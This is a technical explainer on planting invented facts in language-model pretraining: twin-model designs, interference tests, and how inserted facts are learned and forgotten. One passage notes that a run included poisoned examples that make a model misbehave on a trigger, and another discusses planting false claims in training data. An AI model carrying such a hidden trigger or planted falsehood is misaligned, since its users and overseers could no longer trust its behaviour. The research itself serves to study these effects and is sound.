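The standard model, which serves as the baseline, was not trained on Dora's biography. It still gives the right college more probability than a random string of letters, because it has learned which colleges Americans tend to attend. Suppose, for illustration, that its average log probability for the right college is −8 (about 0.03 percent), both for people assigned 16 copies and for people assigned none. Suppose also that the perturbed model's average is −1 (37 percent) for people with 16 copies and −6 (0.25 percent)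 for people with none.

The total effect for people with 16 copies is then $-1 - (-8) = 7$. Spillover accounts for $-6 - (-8) = 2$ of this, because the perturbed model has learned that biographies in this style name a college at this point. The remaining $-1 - (-6) = 5$ comes from each person's own 16 copies. A researcher who had only the twins would attribute all 7 to the person's own copies, while one who had only the perturbed model would find the 5 but miss the spillover.

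These are averages over many people. To measure how the copies of Dora's biography affected the answer about her, the researcher would need another run with every insertion except that biography, and repeats of that run if the effect were small.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of $Y$. When the prompt included the rest of a biography, the perturbed 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens gave nearly all the missing details correctly after 16 copies. Its accuracy was much lower when the prompt included only a name. The Hubble models never produced an identification number from the name alone, although they could pick the right one from a list. Inserted documents can therefore affect a model even when one test measures an effect near zero.

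### Ten experiments in one run

Training a full twin for every experiment would be expensive, so Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into one run of 210 billion tokens, which produced the model OLMo-2-1B-Exp. Besides the invented facts already described, they added 500,000 synthetic school mathematics problems, answers to benchmark questions, and poisoned examples that make the model misbehave when a trigger appears. Altogether they changed 3.7 billion tokens.

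The twin is Ai2's OLMo-2-1B. The two learning-rate schedules differ only after step 90,000, so Bordt and Pawelczyk took Ai2's checkpoint from that step and finished training it with their own steeper learning-rate decline. It is still only a near twin, because Ai2 trained the first 90,000 steps separately and neither run was repeated.

The overall difference between the two models is very small. The final validation loss was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them. On 10,000 benchmark questions that were not used in the experiments, accuracy was 55.15 percent with the experiments and 55.51 percent without them. This 0.36-point gap is no evidence of harm, because the standard error of each score is about half a point.

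The effects on targeted behaviour are much larger. On five-step mathematics problems, OLMo-2-1B-Exp scored 51.5 percent and its twin 5.8 percent, close to the 4.3 percent expected from guessing. On one-step problems the scores were 99.6 and 39.2 percent, so the twin could solve many of these problems too.

In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk found 1,000 passages that Ai2's model could reproduce and removed every exact copy from the training data for OLMo-2-1B-Exp. The new model still completed 74.4 percent of them word for word. Many memorised passages were software licences and other standard text that has many near-copies in the corpus. A researcher who had only Ai2's model could easily have concluded that it reproduced these passages because it was trained on those exact copies.

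### Do the insertions interfere with each other?

Both designs assume that one insertion does not change the result of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk state this assumption formally. Let $Y_i^S$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ in a run that contains the set of experiments $S$. The $n$ experiments are independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every set } T \text{ of the other experiments}$$

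where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution over repeated runs. If this holds, the result of experiment $i$ in the joint run, minus the result in the twin with no experiments, estimates the effect that it would have had in a run of its own. Two experiments that teach similar skills could violate the assumption, as could a large experiment that changes the model as a whole.

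Wei and colleagues checked for interference by training three more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, each with only one kind of insertion: copyright material (such as book passages), privacy material (such as biographies) or test questions. On its own kind of material, each model performed like the model trained with all three. This is good evidence that, for example, the book passages did not distort the results for biographies. Interference can still occur within a category, as the spillover between biographies shows. They did not run this check on the 8B models.

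Training a separate model for each of ten experiments would defeat the purpose of combining them. Bordt and Pawelczyk's alternative, continual pretraining dependence testing, uses short runs that a researcher can do before the main one:

1. Load an intermediate checkpoint together with its optimizer state. They used OLMo-2-1B after 100,000 steps.
2. Train for 100 steps, about 210 million tokens, with around 1 percent of the text replaced by data from a single experiment.
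3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data the model has not seen.
4. Go back to the checkpoint and repeat this for each of the other experiments, then once more with the data from all of them together.
5. Arrange the changes in a table, with a row for each training set and a column for each outcome. The diagonal shows what each experiment did to its own outcome, and large entries elsewhere indicate interference.
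6. Compare the entries with ordinary fluctuation. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained for 2,000 steps without any experiment, measured the outcomes every 100 steps, and used an interval twice as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest values.

They first tried the test on benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect dependence. They found no significant effect of one of their own experiments on another. Repeating the test with a much later checkpoint, and with the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models, gave the same result.

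The method cannot test the experiment that removed passages, because the checkpoint has already seen them and 100 steps without them make no difference. It tests the experiments individually and all together, but not in every combination. The invented facts make up 1 percent of the data in the test but made up only 0.012 percent in the full run, so they are about 80 times as dense in the test. The higher density makes interference easier to detect, but the test could still miss an interaction that takes many thousands of steps to develop, so the finding is best read as ruling out strong, quick interference.

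### Changing documents that are already there

Researchers can also build twins by altering the text that a model was going to see anyway. *Rewriting History* sets out a general recipe for this:

1. Select test items on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at some checkpoint, such as facts that it has just learned.
2. Find documents in the preceding stretch of training data that might be responsible.
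3. Change or replace those documents, go back to the checkpoint before that stretch, and retrain with the original optimizer state and learning rate.

Nadkarni and colleagues tried it on the 1B and 7B OLMo 2 models, early in pretraining. They replaced every document in the stretch that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France" for the capital of France. These made up 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch. Accuracy on the newly learned facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above the level reached by always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, 17 to 44 percent of the documents, accuracy dropped to that level. Scores on other facts hardly changed in either case.

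Documents that mention both names therefore contribute to learning but do not explain all of it. The more drastic replacement is harder to interpret because it changes much of the data and could affect learning in other ways. Results for the other facts changed only slightly, which suggests that the replacement did not simply damage the model.

They repeated every retraining run three to five times, and also retrained on the unaltered data as a control. In one experiment they selected science questions that the 7B model had answered correctly at a given checkpoint, so its score on them was 100 percent by construction. When they retrained on the same data, the average score was only 80.6 percent, because some of the original answers had been lucky. Replacing the most relevant documents lowered it to 50.6 percent. The effect of the replacement was therefore about 30 points, whereas a comparison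 with the original checkpoint would have given 49.

A researcher could also use this recipe for planted facts, by editing existing documents to state a false claim while leaving their style, length and position almost unchanged. The twins would differ by only a few words per document, whereas newly written documents also introduce a new style and replace some ordinary text. But such small edits may have no measurable effect.

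### What twins offer interpretability

Model diffing compares a model's internals with those of a reference model to find what training changed. For a fact planted after post-training, the usual reference is the model before the extra fine-tuning. The difference then includes everything the fine-tuning changed, not just the fact. A second fine-tuning run on other text can separate the fact's effects from the rest, and Nutter and colleagues use a control matched in the number of tokens. For a fact planted during pretraining from scratch, the starting weights are random and no use as a reference, because the model has learned nearly everything since. A twin has learned the same language and general knowledge, but not the fact.

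Even identical reruns diverge, so some of the internal differences between twins will have nothing to do with the documents. A third run, again without the documents, would show how large this noise is. If a diffing tool finds as many differences between the two control models as between the twins, its output is not evidence about the planted content.

Twins also provide known answers for testing data attribution, which tries to trace a model's output to the training documents responsible for it. Dora Sloan's identification number appears only in her biography, so a method that traces the number to unrelated web pages is wrong. Her nationality is harder to attribute, because standard models can often guess nationality from a name, and thousands of other documents may contribute. Twins show the effect of the inserted documents as a group, but not how much each of 256 identical copies contributed.

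Twin runs also give a target for removing knowledge. After a successful removal, the perturbed model should know no more about the removed biographies than its standard twin, and just as much as before about everything else. Wei and colleagues tried three removal methods on half of the texts that had 256 copies. All three also damaged the model's knowledge of the other half, which it was supposed to keep.

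Twin runs show which documents caused the model to learn Dora's college, but not which weights store it or which circuit (a group of connected components that together carry out a task) retrieves it. Wei and colleagues suggest using their insertions to study whether knowledge is stored in particular weights, but leave this for future work. Training can spread a fact over many weights, so there may be no single location to find, and another run could store the fact elsewhere.

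Finding neurons that remove the fact when switched off does not establish a unique location for it either, because switching off a different set might have the same effect. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines a claim that a small set of neurons is responsible for language models' false statements. It finds that the neurons predict such statements and have a causal effect as a group, but that this does not establish a unique location. It recommends testing separately whether a tool detects a behaviour and whether it locates the mechanism. Inserted documents provide a known answer only for the detection test.

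## How does a model learn an inserted fact?

A language model learns an inserted fact gradually. Each time it trains on a passage that states the fact, the probability it gives to the right answer jumps, then declines as it trains on other text. If the model sees the passage again soon enough, the gains add up. This account comes from a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, which introduced the method of resuming an open pretraining run to insert facts.

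### The OLMo experiment

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that do not exist, and divided the passages into three groups of 40. The model trained on each passage in the first group ten times in identical wording, each in the second group ten times in different wordings, and each in the third group once. Repetitions came 100 steps apart, or roughly 420 million tokens at about 4.2 million tokens per step, which is close to the spacing of Hubble's most repeated texts. The researchers placed each passage at the front of a training sequence and cut the same number of tokens from the end, so the batches otherwise matched those of the original run. After 1,000 steps they stopped inserting passages and trained for another 1,500 steps.

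Each passage comes with 15 probes, which are sentences that end in a short answer. The researchers measure how probable the model finds that answer, given the rest of the sentence. There are five probes of each of three kinds, and the passage on the fortieth government of Mars shows how they differ:

- A memorisation probe repeats a sentence from the passage. Mars "underwent significant political reform under", and the answer is "Zorgon's leadership".
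- A semantic probe paraphrases that sentence and keeps the answer. Mars "experienced substantial political transformation during" Zorgon's leadership.
- A compositional probe requires the model to combine sentences. The passage mentions a diplomatic initiative with the moon Deimos, and the next sentence describes the initiative as an effort to establish ties between planets. The probe asks which of Mars's moons the effort to establish such ties led to an agreement with.

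A model might guess Deimos without having seen the passage, because the real Mars has only two moons. The measure of learning is therefore how much the probability of Deimos rises after the model trains on the passage.

### Measuring a single exposure

Chang and colleagues call this rise effectivity. Let $\ell(q;\theta_t)$ be the log probability of the answer to probe $q$ just before training step $t$, and let $t_i$ be the step at which the model trains on the passage for the $i$-th time. They find the step $t_i^*$ within the next 50 at which the log probability is highest, and compare it with the starting value:

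$$t_i^* = \underset{t_i < t \le t_i + 50}{\arg\max}\; \ell(q;\theta_t), \qquad \mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{t_i^*}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

An effectivity of 0.2, for example, would mean that one exposure multiplied the probability of the answer by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$.

The answer's probability peaks some steps after the exposure because the optimizer's running averages spread the passage's contribution over many steps. With OLMo's setting of $\beta_1 = 0.9$, about half of that contribution has reached the weights after 7 steps, and 90 percent after 22. Each step also trains the model on unrelated text, which may push the probability back down.

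Taking the highest of 50 noisy values biases the measure upwards, so even a passage from which the model learned nothing would tend to have a slightly positive effectivity. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than any single value.

### What each exposure adds

In all three groups, the log probability rose immediately after the model trained on a passage and fell afterwards. The rise was largest on memorisation probes, smaller on semantic probes and smallest on compositional ones. The first exposure to a passage had the largest effect, and each later exposure added roughly the same amount as the others.

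Chang and colleagues found that their 7B model gained more from each exposure than their 1B model, even when they trained both at the same learning rate. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues likewise found that their 8B model memorised inserted texts after fewer copies than their 1B model did in every test.

The log probability of the right answer can rise while the model remains unlikely to give it. Suppose the answer starts at a log probability of −8, or a probability of about 0.03 percent. Reaching 50 percent requires a gain of 7.3, which would take 37 exposures at 0.2 per exposure, even if nothing faded in between. Chang and colleagues did not test what their models would write when asked about Mars, so their study shows how knowledge accumulates but not when it becomes usable.

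Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured the accuracy of models' answers instead. They pretrained models from scratch on data containing 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how many times each fact appeared and varied the documents it appeared in. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was about chance for facts absent from the training data and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 100 exposures to 1,000 adds about as much accuracy as going from 10 to 100.

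### Do later checkpoints learn facts less well?

Chang and colleagues found that models did not learn new facts faster as pretraining progressed from 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. The learning rate of the 7B run fell by almost two thirds over that stretch, which could have hidden an improvement, so they repeated the test with the same constant learning rate for all three checkpoints. The later ones still gained no more per exposure. The earliest 1B checkpoint's probabilities fluctuated wildly, so a small model may need a certain amount of pretraining before it can learn facts steadily.

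*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that later checkpoints do worse. Kim, Lee and colleagues also used OLMo 1B and 7B, and a slightly enlarged set of Chang and colleagues' passages. But they trained each checkpoint on 210 million tokens of PubMed biomedical abstracts, with the passages mixed in, instead of continuing the original run. They measured the relative improvement in the probes' average log probability over this training. The table gives it for the 1B model, in percent, at three peak learning rates.

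| Peak learning rate | 118,000 steps | 369,000 steps | 554,000 steps | 738,000 steps (end of pretraining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.0004 (main setting) | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |

These results hardly conflict with those of Chang and colleagues. Their two later 1B checkpoints convert to about 118,000 and 358,000 steps, close to the first two columns of the table. Between those columns, the gain in the main setting falls by only 0.4 points. Most of the decline comes in the second half of pretraining, which they did not test for the 1B model.

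The decline also depends on the learning rate. The schedule lowers the rate to its minimum by the end of pretraining, and restarting at 0.0004 raises it to about where it was near the beginning. When training restarted at 0.0001 instead, the last checkpoint learned slightly more than the first. The higher rate also did more damage to the last checkpoint's existing knowledge. The checkpoint's average score on six standard benchmarks dropped by 19.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent at the lower rate.

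The two measures also cover different periods. Effectivity covers learning only up to the peak after each exposure, whereas Kim and colleagues measured what remained after all the training, so their figure combines learning with forgetting. For passages that the last checkpoint saw only once, the answers were less probable at the end than before the training began. The unfamiliar subject of the medical abstracts also seems to have widened the gap between the earliest and latest checkpoints, which shrank from 6.4 points to 3.4 when ordinary web text was used instead.

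There is little reason to expect a late checkpoint to learn much less from each exposure than an earlier one if facts are planted in a resumed run with its original data and learning rate, but there is reason to expect this if a finished base model is restarted at a high learning rate on specialised text. Kim and colleagues leave open whether models also learn less from each exposure as pretraining progresses. *LMEnt* (2025) presents 12 models whose pretraining data carry labels for every entity mentioned. These models could help answer the question, and the paper lists finding the most receptive stage of pretraining among their uses.

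### Knowledge entropy

Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in the model's feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that seem to store much of its factual knowledge. A feed-forward layer turns its input $x$ into a weighted sum of $m$ fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_m v_m$$

The input determines the coefficients $c_i$, and the "memory vectors" $v_i$ are part of the model's weights. For each layer, Kim and colleagues average the size of each coefficient over many tokens, divide by the total to get shares $p_i$, and compute the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. The knowledge entropy is the sum of these entropies over all layers. It is high when the model uses its memory vectors about equally and low when it relies on a few of them.

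Knowledge entropy fell throughout pretraining in both OLMo models. This could affect how a model learns new facts, because the gradient for $v_i$ is proportional to $c_i$, so training changes the most active vectors most. If a model relies on fewer vectors, each new fact is more likely to overwrite something already stored in them.

The correlation between knowledge entropy and the gain from training was 0.94, but this is weak evidence, since any two quantities that fall steadily during pretraining would correlate. Kim and colleagues got stronger evidence by altering the final 1B checkpoint. When they scaled up the weights that activate the less active half of its memory vectors, the model learned more of the inserted passages and forgot less. When they instead made those vectors even less active, the model learned less and forgot more.

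However, the altered model still did worse than a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining with similar knowledge entropy, and the same treatment harmed earlier checkpoints. The measured change is also small, as the 1B model's values are all about 143 to 144. Knowledge entropy is probably part of the explanation, but the dependence on learning rate suggests the abrupt restart matters at least as much.

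### The plateau before recall

A model trained from scratch may go through a period when it cannot yet learn individual facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How do language models learn facts?*, using a small, 44-million-parameter model trained only on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Each test biography used sentence templates that the model had not seen for that person, so reciting a memorised sentence would not help.

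They compared the model's loss on the attributes with that of an ideal guesser, who knows how common each employer is but nothing about any particular person. If there were 100 equally common employers, the guesser's loss would be $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, and a model could only do better by knowing who works where. Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned the overall frequencies and matched the guesser.
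2. Its loss then stayed at that level. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. The loss fell again as the model learned facts about individuals.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needs for recall. Attention moves information between positions in a text. To recall where a person works, the model has to gather the parts of the name, look up what it has stored about that name, and bring the employer to the position where it predicts the next word. Until the model can do the last step, an error in predicting the employer does not produce a useful correction at the name, so the model learns slowly.

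Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving one model's attention patterns at different points in training and imposing them on a new model as it trained. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with patterns from an untrained model, apparently because the early patterns focus on words such as "works at" rather than on the name.

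This could explain why Chang and colleagues saw a jump after the first exposure. Their models had trained on at least 168 billion tokens and presumably already had a mechanism for recalling facts about named things. If facts are mixed in from the start of a new run, the model sees the first of them before it has this mechanism, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the final model does not retain data it saw before the plateau ended. They also found that new people became easier to learn as training progressed, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues report. But Zucchet and colleagues' model only recalled biographies, and they only speculate that similar plateaus occur for particular skills in ordinary pretraining.

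The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the model then learned about the rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave better final recall than an even mix throughout. A researcher who trains a small model from scratch with thousands of planted facts could use the same order.

### Recognition comes before recall

While a model is learning a fact, whether it "knows" the fact depends on how it is asked. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, each worded ten ways. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After each pass through the data, they tested recall by asking the models to name the cure, and recognition by asking whether a proposed cure was right. Some of the proposed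 cures were wrong, so a model could not score well by always agreeing.

All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. At some points in training, recognition was well above chance while recall was near zero. In most models recall caught up with more training, but in the smallest Phi-4 model it never did. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and showed no change when either ability appeared. The Hubble models showed the same gap between recognition and recall on identification numbers.

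This experiment inserted the facts through fine-tuning, and Davidson and colleagues say a direct test at pretraining scale remains to be done. Their indirect evidence comes from facts that commercial models encountered in ordinary training. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score for NBA basketball games from around 2013 half the time. When asked to judge a given score, it accepted the correct one in 80 percent of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88 percent.

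They also replaced facts that the models had already learned, rewriting every training sentence with a new answer. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to judge the old answer, they still accepted both. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. A planted falsehood could also leave the true belief in place, and a researcher who asked only open questions would not notice that the belief remained.

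### Why varied wording matters

A model can memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of those people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the pretraining data.

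With one fixed biography per person, the models predicted over 99 percent of the attributes' first tokens correctly during pretraining, but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. A larger model that had seen each biography 1,350 times also failed. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent. Accuracy was 41 percent when only the wording varied, and 70 percent when the same sentences appeared in five different orders.

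To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In models trained on a single version, a classifier could identify the employer in only about 2 percent of cases until just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, as if it had learned that whoever was born on this date and studied at that university works at Meta. A question that gives only the name lacks those cues. In models trained on five varied versions, the classifiers were almost always correct even before the biography mentioned any attribute, so the model had tied the facts to the name.

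Varying every document may be unnecessary. When only some people had several biographies, the models also became better at answering questions about the other people. When the pretraining data included questions and answers about half the people, accuracy on the other half was 86.6 percent, even with a single biography each. A model resumed from an ordinary checkpoint has already been trained on text about many people in many wordings, so exact repetition should hurt it less than it hurt these models.

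Evidence from ordinary pretraining corpora points to a smaller effect from paraphrasing. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, identical copies raised the probability of the target text more per exposure than paraphrases did, even on semantic and compositional probes. But these gains faded faster, and by the end the two groups were about level. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the originals.

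Wei and colleagues trained additional 1B and 8B Hubble models on paraphrases of biographies, written by GPT-4.1 mini, instead of identical copies. When biographies appeared many times, the 8B paraphrase model was better than the original at answering questions that gave only a person's name. But the paraphrase models also trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with their answers, and they failed to answer the original versions. The rephrased mathematics questions in siddharthmb's OLMo 3 run had no effect on test scores either. A model seems to link an attribute to a name more easily than it links an answer to the content of a long question.

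Translations can also be a poor substitute for paraphrases. Gaber and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of English and Arabic and varied how often each invented fact appeared in either language. In their 360-million-parameter model, a mention in the other language helped only 0.9 percent as much as one in the language of the question, so 1,000 Arabic mentions helped with an English question about as much as nine English ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 5.9 percent.

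The cause appears to be a lack of shared tokens. When Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic with a copy of English in which every token had a different number, nothing transferred between the two copies, although their grammar and vocabulary were identical. When they forced matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, a mention in one copy was worth 83 percent of a mention in the other. Shared tokens may also explain why French translations raised accuracy to about 40 percent in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, since a person's name is usually spelled the same in French and English. A fact planted only in English may therefore seem missing when a researcher asks about it in Arabic.

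## How much of an inserted fact is left at the end of pretraining?

If an inserted fact appears in the training data only for a while in the middle of pretraining, the model may retain little of it by the end. Training on other text reduces the gain from each exposure, quickly at first and then more slowly. Anyone who inserts content early needs to know how fast this happens and what slows it down.

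### Measuring what is left

Chang and colleagues call the surviving share of a gain its retainability. They measured it over the 1,500 steps of ordinary training that followed their insertions into the OLMo runs. Let $t_{\text{pre}}$ be the last step before the model first trains on a passage, and let $t^*$ be the step at which the log probability $\ell$ of the right answer peaks after the last exposure. The retainability $t$ steps after that peak is

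$$\mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{t^*+t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_{\text{pre}}})}{\ell(q;\theta_{t^*}) - \ell(q;\theta_{t_{\text{pre}}})}$$

Retainability is the gain that remains divided by the total gain from all the exposures. It is 1 at the peak and 0 once the answer is no more probable than before the first exposure. The ratio can become very large if the model gained almost nothing, so the average excludes outliers.

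Average retainability fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of $t$:

$$\mathcal{R}(t_2) - \mathcal{R}(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The decay constant $a$ measures how fast the model forgets. Under this law, the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law, which describes the probability of the answer better than it describes retainability, because if the log probability falls in proportion to $\log t$, the probability falls as a power of $t$.

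The table gives the decay constants for the 7B model at three checkpoints. A larger number means faster forgetting.

| Probe | Wording of the repetitions | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Identical | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Memorisation | Paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Semantic | Identical | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Semantic | Paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
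| Compositional | Identical | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Compositional | Paraphrased | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the model forgot paraphrased passages more slowly than identical copies on all three kinds of probe. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models. But at the latest checkpoint, the advantage disappears on semantic probes and reverses on compositional ones. In the 1B model at about 500 billion tokens, paraphrased passages faded slightly faster than identical ones on memorisation probes (decay constants of 0.26 against 0.24). The published uncertainties of about 0.002 describe how well a line fits one run, and repeating the run might shift the constants by more than that, so it is unclear whether varied wording slows forgetting.

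### From the peak to zero

Chang and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, and the meaning of a constant of 0.25 depends heavily on that base. A reader can check the base using an appendix table, which gives the point, in "log(Tokens)", at which each fitted line reaches zero. That point is 11.02 for identical copies at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, tested with memorisation probes.

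This logarithm must be base 10, which means the model has lost everything after 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps of 4.2 million tokens each. With a natural logarithm, the figure would be about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of a single batch. The decay constant must use base 10 too. With $a = 0.25$, the line falls from 1 to 0 over four units of the logarithm. In base 10 that is a factor of 10,000, so the line would start to fall below 1 about 2.5 steps after the peak, which fits forgetting that starts almost at once. With a natural logarithm the factor is only 55, and the line would stay at 1 for about 460 steps, although the model had already begun to forget within the 100 steps between exposures.

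The fitted line for identical copies is therefore approximately

$$\mathcal{R}(t) \approx 0.25 \,\log_{10}\frac{25{,}000}{t}$$

The corresponding line for paraphrases has a slope of 0.21 and reaches zero after about 56,000 steps, or 234 billion tokens.

| Steps after the peak | Share left, identical copies | Share left, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 79% |
| 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 37% |
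| 10,000 | 10% | 16% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 7% |

These are shares of a gain in log probability, and the gain in probability itself shrinks faster. For example, if ten identical exposures raise the log probability of an answer from −8 to −5, the answer becomes about 20 times as probable (0.67 percent instead of 0.03). After 1,000 steps, 35 percent of the gain of 3 is left, so the log probability is about −6.95 and the answer is only 2.9 times as probable as it was before the exposures. After 10,000 steps, it is 1.3 times as probable.

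The last two rows of the table are extrapolations. The runs continued for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposures, so the predicted zero is about 17 times further out than anything Chang and colleagues observed. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the slope also moves the zero a long way. The line must also stop falling at some point, possibly before it reaches zero.

Bordt and Pawelczyk followed single exposures for much longer. At nine points in the training of OLMo-2-1B-Exp, they replaced a full batch with other ordinary text and tracked the model's loss on that text. The loss dropped at once, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then rose back to the level of the twin model, which had never seen the batch. The twin is a better baseline than the one in retainability, which compares a model with its own earlier state and so includes changes that ordinary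 training would have caused anyway. It seems reasonable to expect that text a 1.5-billion-parameter model sees once will have almost no measurable effect by the end of pretraining.

### How far apart can repetitions be?

If a gain disappears before the next exposure, every exposure starts from nothing and longer training doesn't help. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. They use the threshold to explain why language models know so little about obscure subjects, whose facts may recur too rarely to build up. They warn that the threshold may not be the point where the fitted lines reach zero, and that it probably varies between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the corpus.

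A gap between exposures that is below the threshold may still be too long for the model to learn the fact well. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that each exposure adds the same gain and that each gain fades independently, following the line for identical copies. The total stops growing once the model loses as much between exposures as it gains from each one. Measured just before the next exposure, it levels off at about 27 times the gain from a single exposure if the fact appears every 100 steps, about 2.4 times if it appears every 1,000 steps, and about an eighth if it appears every 10,000 steps. If something like this holds, the final strength of a fact depends mainly on how often it appears in the last part of training, and much less on the total number of exposures.

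When Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted the number of inserted texts to keep the model's knowledge rising steadily, their program never reached a point where it could stop. It kept inserting about 0.1 to 0.8 million tokens in every 1,000 steps, which cover 2.1 billion tokens of training data. The texts about each of the four invented entities made up around 0.003 percent of all the training data, which Bordt and Pawelczyk offer as a rough estimate of what a model of this size needs to learn such a text robustly. The insertions had to continue partly because the target kept rising, and presumably also because the model was forgetting.

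Batch size also affects the threshold. When Chang and colleagues used 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, the model gained more from each exposure but forgot faster. The decay constant for identical copies at the 500-billion-token checkpoint was 0.31 instead of 0.25. The gain was predicted to reach zero after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion.

Most of that difference comes from counting in tokens. A small batch contains a sixteenth as many tokens, so training on the same amount of text takes 16 times as many steps. The predicted zero only moved from about 25,000 steps to 11,000. But tokens are the right unit for planning an insertion, because they determine how often a fact recurs in a given corpus. A researcher with few GPUs who resumes a large run with a much smaller batch will have to insert the fact at a higher density to get the same result. The exact ratio is uncertain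 because these small-batch runs also restarted the optimizer, which made the early steps unstable.

### Why late checkpoints seem to forget more slowly

In the table of decay constants, the latest checkpoint forgets facts inserted as identical copies more slowly than the earlier checkpoints do. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its lower learning rate rather than to a more mature model retaining new facts better. The learning rate was 0.00028 at the earliest checkpoint, 0.00024 at the middle one and 0.00010 at the latest. At a lower rate, each step on unrelated text changes the weights less and so overwrites less of the fact.

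In the runs where all checkpoints used the same fixed learning rate (about 0.0002, with the smaller batch), the latest checkpoint lost its advantage on memorisation probes, with constants of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35 for identical copies. Semantic probes also showed no improvement at later checkpoints. Compositional probes did improve, especially for paraphrased passages, where the constant fell from 0.30 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.22 at the latest, so later checkpoints may retain that kind of knowledge better.

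Their small-batch runs at each checkpoint's own learning rate only partly support the explanation. As expected, the latest checkpoint forgot more slowly at its own low learning rate than at the higher shared one (0.30 against 0.35). But the earliest checkpoint also forgot more slowly at its own learning rate (0.26 against 0.29), even though that rate was higher than the shared one. This may be because the two sets of runs handled the optimizer state differently.

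Slow forgetting late in training therefore seems to depend mostly on the learning-rate schedule. If a researcher inserts facts into a late checkpoint and then continues training at a higher learning rate, the model will probably forget them about as fast as an early checkpoint would, or faster.

### Inserting during only part of the run

Hubble tests the effect of timing directly. Wei and colleagues trained six additional 1B models on 100 billion tokens each. Four received all of the usual insertions within a single quarter of training, and two received them within a single half.

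The model that saw the insertions only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, even though some texts appeared 256 times. The model that saw them only in the last quarter had memorised more than the ordinary perturbed model, whose insertions were spread over the whole run. In checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, memorisation of Wikipedia passages and news headlines with 256 copies rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they stopped, and then declined.

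The four quarter-length runs all had the same copies in the same amount of text, so a text with 256 copies appeared about once every 98 million tokens in each run. Density therefore cannot explain why the first-quarter and last-quarter models differed. It may partly explain why the last-quarter model did better than the evenly spread one, because the last-quarter copies were four times as close together as well as nearer the end of training.

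The learning rate in Hubble fell along a curve from 0.0004 to 0.00004, and was already about a quarter of its peak when the last quarter of training began. Each late exposure would therefore have changed the weights less than an early one, yet more of the late content survived. Evidently, the short training that followed, with its small updates, helped retention more than large updates during insertion did.

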